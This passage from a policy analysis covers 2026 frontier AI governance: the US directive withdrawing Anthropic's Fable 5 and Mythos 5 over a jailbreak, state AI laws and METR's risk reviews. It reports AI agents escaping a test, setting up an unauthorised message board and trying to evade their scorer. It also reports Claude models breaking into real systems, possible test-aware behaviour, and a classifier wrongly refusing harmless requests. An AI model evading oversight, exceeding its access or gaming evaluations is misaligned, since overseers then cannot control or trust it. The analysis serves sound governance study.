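| 2 June | Executive Order 14,409 creates a voluntary review of new models | The president's control of federal agencies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law |
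| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Voluntary agreement |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions | Export control law |
| 29 September | Trump signs an order on "super intelligence" | Executive order |
| Early October | Trump puts the head of national intelligence in charge of an AI task force | Presidential appointment |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

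Anthropic's contract terms barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February the company refused to loosen those terms. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Congress intended that label for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, and no US company had received it before.

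Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law that some supporters of nationalisation favour, to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act implied that the models were too important to do without, while the label implied that they were too risky to use. The Pentagon applied only the label, so no court had to decide whether the Act can be used to force a developer to remove safeguards.

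Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results. In March a federal judge in California blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different procurement law. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that the label was still in force in mid-June. Some commentators had predicted that it would not survive its first court challenge.

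The Pentagon is entitled to choose its suppliers and could have ended the contract. The label goes further by stopping defence contractors from using Anthropic's products, which penalises the company for a disagreement over contract terms.

### Executive Order 14,409

The administration's main policy on new models was much milder. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The earlier plan allowed 90 days for security testing, and the final order allows 30. According to R Street, industry leaders had argued that the longer period would slow American developers relative to China.

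The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the NSA decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. It does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

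The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the scheme. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The scheme would also put sensitive information about models and software flaws into federal systems, making those systems a target for hackers.

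The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and elsewhere the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

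At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

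The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not release the text, though an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore had to rely on the company's description. The letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

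#### The government's account

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest defence of the order, which Sacks gave. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's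 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risk itself. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

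Some evidence supports the claim that officials tried persuasion first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic may therefore have known roughly what the dispute was about, even though the letter did not explain it.

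#### The company's account

Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Testers from Anthropic, the US and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills.

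Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which makes the Amazon report look slightly more serious. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls could not withdraw.

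Over 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government because Kessler had named CAISI as the body it uses to assess models.

The published evidence favours Anthropic's position on this jailbreak. However, the company had a strong commercial reason to play the jailbreak down, and the government has not published its own assessment. Officials may also have feared that one successful bypass would soon lead to a broader one.

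### Who lost access

The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The executive order had just instructed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such defensive tools. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by R Street said the directive was an "own goal" if its purpose was national defence.

Nextgov, which published *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), reported in June that parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5 amid the supply-chain dispute. The agency was supposed to judge the hacking ability of new models, and it now had less access to one of the best models.

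Businesses could be affected even if none of their staff had ever opened Fable directly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents may all send requests to a model in the background. A company would need to find every such connection and work out which foreign employees or contractors could reach it.

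Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that firms and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the US government can revoke it within days. Most countries cannot solve this by training their own frontier models, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

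Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an order meant to keep American technology away from rivals may have given allies a reason to depend on China, although 18 days is too short to tell how many will.

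### How the controls ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The exemption included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

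In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His use of "approve" is striking because the government had just disclaimed any system of compulsory approval.

In response to the directive, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. After the directive ended, the classifier continued to inconvenience users because it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to an older model. Some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions too, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

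Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane observes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

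### Is using a model an export?

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had previously sent such letters to NVIDIA about chips for China. The letters do not require a declared emergency, unlike an order to close wire networks under section 706.

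Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

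Lawyers have found several weaknesses in this reasoning:

- **Access.** Someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never obtains the model itself. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not reach that far.
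- **Scope.** The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries and users. The directive covered every foreign national, including a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own office.
- **The controlled item.** The law covers technical information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, but the letter did not say which items Fable and Mythos would help anyone make or use.

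Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government might respond that access gives away some of the technology, since a foreign company could put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay argues against this because existing rules do not treat showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the original from it.

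Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Export law fits model weights best, and it might also cover dangerous outputs, such as code for an attack. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify unless the safeguards are too weak to stop those outputs, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may give the court a reason not to decide the case. The ruling in *Youngstown* was quick, but it still took about three times as long as the June controls lasted.

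### Voluntary reviews under pressure

The government began testing new models well before June. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let CAISI's predecessor examine major models before and after release. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. These agreements gave officials useful access, but the public did not see the results and some developers had not joined.

The June directive also affected OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On the day that Mythos returned to selected organisations, OpenAI released the model only to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It released the model widely in July. OpenAI had agreed to the delay, though Perez says it did so under protest, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the limited preview "government-mandated".

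At the House hearing, a Democratic member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. Companies will probably therefore treat the voluntary review as compulsory. They would then face much of the burden of a licensing system without the published standards, deadlines or appeals that a licensing statute could provide.

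Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, dedicated staff, and a large amount of computing power for official testing. This should help CAISI find problems sooner, but it also makes the testers depend partly on a company whose products they judge.

Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which capabilities worry them, BIS could publish a control that describes those capabilities and applies to every developer. Companies would then know what might trigger a restriction, and officials would find it harder to single out one company.

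### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that developers coordinate checks as their models reached new levels of capability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and OpenAI committed to having the evaluators.

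This informal accord could let developers slow down together instead of waiting for one to go first. But it created no legal duty, and a company that fell behind would have a reason to leave. Perez adds that agreeing on the pace of development does not settle who may stop a system that is already running.

On 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Within a week, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Associated Press also reports that the task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

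It is too early to judge the Force's work. Its 120-day task ends between 27 January and 1 February 2027, depending on whether the period began with the order or with Clayton's selection.

*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton's role extends beyond national security to leading discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), a profile published two weeks later, quotes an admirer who calls Clayton "hyper-competent".

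A capable coordinator could be valuable, because a dozen agencies have some responsibility for AI. But the director of national intelligence oversees the spy agencies, and policy that begins in that office is likely to be more secretive than a civilian regulator's. Israel's use of the Shin Bet to trace Covid-19 contacts raised a similar concern. Clayton's leadership of the task force gives the security state more influence over who will have the power to shut down a model, although it does not by itself give Clayton that power. A less careful successor could also inherit the position.

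### What eighteen days can show

The government's June directive took Fable, a widely used model, off the market within hours, three days after the model's release. This worked only because Fable was not an open-weight model.

The directive was much less precise. It was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. Even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped an American user from passing Fable's answers to someone abroad. The directive also did not restrict other models that could do the same work.

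Nobody can tell whether the directive prevented an attack. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that without it there was a 5% chance per year that somebody would use the jailbreak to cause serious harm. The chance of this happening in any 18 days would be

1 − 0.95^(18/365) ≈ 0.25%

so those 18 days would have passed quietly 99.75% of the time even if the government had done nothing. The lack of an attack is therefore almost no evidence for the directive. It is not evidence against it either, because preventing a 0.25% chance of a sufficiently terrible attack could be worth a great deal of disruption.

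Better evidence may exist but not be public. Anthropic's own policy required it to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Those records might show whether anyone tried the technique between 9 and 12 June. They could not show what people would have tried later, and researchers have no other episode to compare with this one.

The directive also shows how such powers could be abused. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. This looks like favouritism, although the request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 is evidence that the concern extended beyond Anthropic. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government made a sincere mistake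 or was retaliating.

The process also had few internal checks. Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so withdrawing a model worldwide required fewer approvals than a single export of a controlled product.

The government undid the directive quickly, which counts in its favour. But the commitments, the threat of new controls and the precedent for later presidents remained, which is a small version of the ratchet that Higgs described.

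### Who should be able to block a release?

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models. In its statement of 12 June, it called for this power to be exercised through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the directive had failed this standard. Days earlier, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model when an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because it would bind competitors and make sudden shutdowns less likely.

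R Street would give officials less power. It argues that because all software has flaws, a government that can withdraw a model whenever someone reports a flaw can withdraw any model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that large companies could capture an approval system and that only a few models might get through. These are good reasons for a high threshold, but less convincing reasons for giving officials no power at all, since the next jailbreak could reveal a capability that other models lack.

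Kessler defended the existing discretion and told the committee that more regulation did not mean more national security. A list of forbidden capabilities could miss a new danger, and publishing it might help attackers. Members of both parties were still uneasy about the discretion. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

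Perez would combine emergency authority with a right for supervisors and independent evaluators to see the evidence. Under such a statute, an evaluator could have received the Amazon report on 12 June and tried the same requests on other models. Anthropic had done a version of this check before it published its statement that night, so the check need not take weeks. If other models had given the same answers, officials would have had to drop the order or explain why it applied only to Fable. If only Fable had given practical help with a devastating attack, officials could have stopped the model at once and defended the decision in court within days.

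## Targeted AI laws in operation

The June directive against Fable stretched an export law that Congress had written with other products in mind. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws specifically for advanced AI, with published thresholds, listed duties and maximum fines. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which covers practically every major frontier developer in the world. LawAI thinks the California and New York laws are starting to work as a national standard for catastrophic AI risk.

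### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) was the first of the three state laws, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

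| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | All providers; the strictest duties apply above 10²⁵ operations or if the European Commission designates the model |
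| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Same, but without whistleblower protection; file a disclosure statement every two years | Same as California; file a disclosure statement every year; pay for an annual independent audit | Document the model and its training data; for the riskiest models, also test them, reduce the risks and keep them secure |
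| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
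| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so these laws do not protect against a security agency that uses AI harmfully but legally.

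Each developer writes its own safety framework. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety, so companies have a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass it.

American fines are small for large AI developers. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, neither law lists any safety ground for rejecting it, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

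The state laws differ mainly on audits. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omitted them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the Illinois law a shift from transparency to verification. Both laws require an anonymous channel for employees, with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly says that Illinois went beyond California in requiring one.

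New York's law gives officials slightly more room to adapt. The amended text published by the New York State Senate lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation, and makes large developers pay the office's costs. The office has no discretion over whether a model may run. Perez observes that state AI laws generally require reporting, assessment or disclosure without giving anyone the power to stop a system.

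The EU's powers are much stronger. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are still targeted, because the AI Act limits them to general-purpose models and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

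### Results so far

Only California's law and the EU's rules were in force by early December 2026. No fine under either was publicly known, and the Commission had been able to fine these providers for only four months. A study of whether the laws changed companies' behaviour would have less than a year of data from California and none from New York or Illinois.

Published frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 works, though they are its most visible product, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, according to the law's own findings. SB 53 added a penalty for breaking the frameworks, a standard list of contents, and a duty to publish for any large developer that had not already done so.

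The incident reports are confidential. Developers send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Because so few companies are covered, the Californian summary may contain little more than the number of incidents reported. A low number could mean that frontier AI had been safe, that companies had missed incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the legal definition.

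The definition is surprisingly narrow. All three states recognise only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

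If a foreign intelligence service copied an American company's best model, the company would therefore have no duty under these laws to tell the state until somebody was hurt. This is a serious omission, because officials would want to know at once, and theft of model weights is one of the main reasons people give for putting AI companies under state control.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a borderline case. They injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could apply. According to Perez, the agents set up an unauthorised message board and tried to evade the automated system that was scoring them. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability rather than their honesty, so the exemption for tests might not apply. The company could still argue that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, but it disclosed the incident publicly anyway.

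Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. These cases probably fall outside the definition, because Claude had not deceived its developer and there were no reported injuries.

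One of those four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The legal reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. The difference between California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline therefore matters much less than the seven-month delay in discovery.

### Below the compute threshold

The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has access to the real figures and wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have assumed that the laws covered these models.

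The state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic's side that Kaplan's figures include reinforcement learning. If the figures had left it out, the models might still have exceeded the threshold. The post also quotes Kaplan as writing that many models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

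Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all of them. One reader of the post guesses that Fable and Mythos were above the threshold. If even one was, Anthropic is a "frontier developer", because a company gains that status by training, or starting to train, a single model above the line. Most of the duties, however, apply to each frontier model separately. For a Claude model below the line, California would not require Anthropic to:

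- cover the model in its safety framework;
- publish a report when releasing it;
- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using it internally; or
- report a critical safety incident involving it, although the law encourages this.

A company that trained every model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have none of these duties in any of the three states, however large it was. Its employees would still have whistleblower protection in California, because that part of SB 53 applies to "foundation models" of any size. The equivalent definition in Illinois covers only frontier models, so an employee who warned about a smaller model would have weaker protection under that law.

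Anthropic may well apply the same safety policy to its smaller models voluntarily, but the law would not require it to, and a less careful competitor could legally publish nothing.

Counting later training toward the compute threshold helps a little. If a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and then releases three updates, each requiring another 10²⁵, the third update brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the state laws begin to apply. A developer could avoid this by training a new base model more efficiently, which it might want to do anyway.

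The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' 10²⁶, so its strictest duties presumptively apply to models trained with an amount of compute between the two. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria. This power is more durable than a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell fourfold a year, adopting the EU's threshold would keep models with that capability covered by the American states' laws for only about 20 months longer.

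Smaller training runs are also a problem for international agreements that rely on inspecting large clusters, as backslashN points out.

#### Revenue and capability

The simplest fix would be to stop requiring a company to meet both tests. A statute could cover the most capable models of any developer with more than $500 million in revenue, however little compute they used. A company knows its revenue before it starts training, and accountants already audit the figure. Limiting the duty to its most capable models would spare the company from reporting on every small translation tool.

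A revenue test would not cover a well-funded start-up with no product, or a developer that released a dangerous open-weight model for free. Anthropic's proposed alternative, a test based on research spending, would cover the start-up. Covering the developer would require a test of what its model can do.

Gupta and Reddie want regulators to use regularly updated benchmarks that measure whether a system can help cause particular kinds of harm. They argue that a compute threshold misses harmful systems below it and includes harmless ones above it. Their examples include small models that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware. Those models have about a thousandth as many parameters as the smallest language models. A law on general-purpose models would not cover them at any threshold, so they need rules on weapons instead.

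Capability tests for general-purpose models are hard to design. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to be a useful assistant, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems.

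Developers could also manipulate a model's measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside other measures.

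California has a chance to fix its definition soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds, though the legislature would have to pass any change. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A revenue threshold does well on all three criteria, but developers can't easily tell in advance whether they will meet a capability threshold, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. It would be sensible to use revenue to identify the large developers and reserve capability tests for everyone else.

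### What outside reviewers could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasons that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them.

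In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

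This result is less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. If limited ability is the main protection, each more capable model weakens it, and a review of July's models is weak evidence about December's.

The review also shows that partial disclosure can leave even careful readers too optimistic about a company's monitoring. METR saw an internal version of the risk report, and examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 allows similar omissions by letting developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

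METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR says the company's feedback changed no conclusions. A less cooperative company could have used those rights to suppress the criticism.

Preparing for an outside review helped Anthropic find a break-in by Claude that it had missed. It had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. While gathering material to share with METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The search was thorough, but it relied partly on a Claude model to judge the behaviour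 of Claude models.

METR had much deeper access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

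A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But even with extensive private data, METR could conclude only that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This uncertainty makes the state laws hard to enforce. If a company's framework requires stronger safeguards above a threshold, an attorney general who wants to fine the company for lacking them has to prove that a model crossed the threshold.

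The Illinois audits will fix some of these problems. Auditors will see unredacted material, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays them, and the public will read a redacted report. A bigger limitation is that the auditors have to determine whether the developer substantially complied with the law and its own framework, while METR asked whether the models were dangerous. A company could pass the Illinois audit by perfectly following a weak framework, so Illinois would learn more if it also required an independent opinion on the risk itself.

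### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Claude's four break-ins are also evidence of what AI models can do to real computer systems. Anthropic reports that the January 2026 break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the ability is not limited to the newest models. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is usual in such tests. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what someone could do with a stolen or open-weight model than of what an ordinary customer could do.

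Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents, which is some evidence that good defences still work. But this is a single case, and a technology company is probably better defended than a hospital or small business.

Automation could also make attacks cheap enough to repeat many times. Suppose an AI agent can attack a network for $200 an attempt (an invented figure), so $10,000 buys 50 attempts. If the network had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real defenders would probably notice the early attempts and respond. Even so, a defence that is good enough against a few expensive human attackers may not be good enough when attacks are automated and cheap to repeat.

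Improving cyber defences calls for narrow rules other than those in the three state laws. Those laws cover a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the damage could reach the catastrophic level. An attack in which a criminal directs an agent to break into one hospital meets neither condition. Duties on the hospital, the software supplier and the seller of model access would help more. These could include prompt security updates, tested backups, and identity checks that make stolen or resold accounts harder to use.

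Supervising every large data centre would add little against such a criminal, who could run an open-weight model on a private server.

The case for government power is stronger for the most capable closed models. Their developers still hold the weights, and safeguards and account checks limit what customers can do. A theft or an open release would remove both protections. That risk justifies compulsory security standards for the weights, tests before release, and a power to halt the release of a model that can break into hardened networks. A statute can limit these measures to a few developers and let a court review them. The state laws now require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but they do not require the protection to be adequate.

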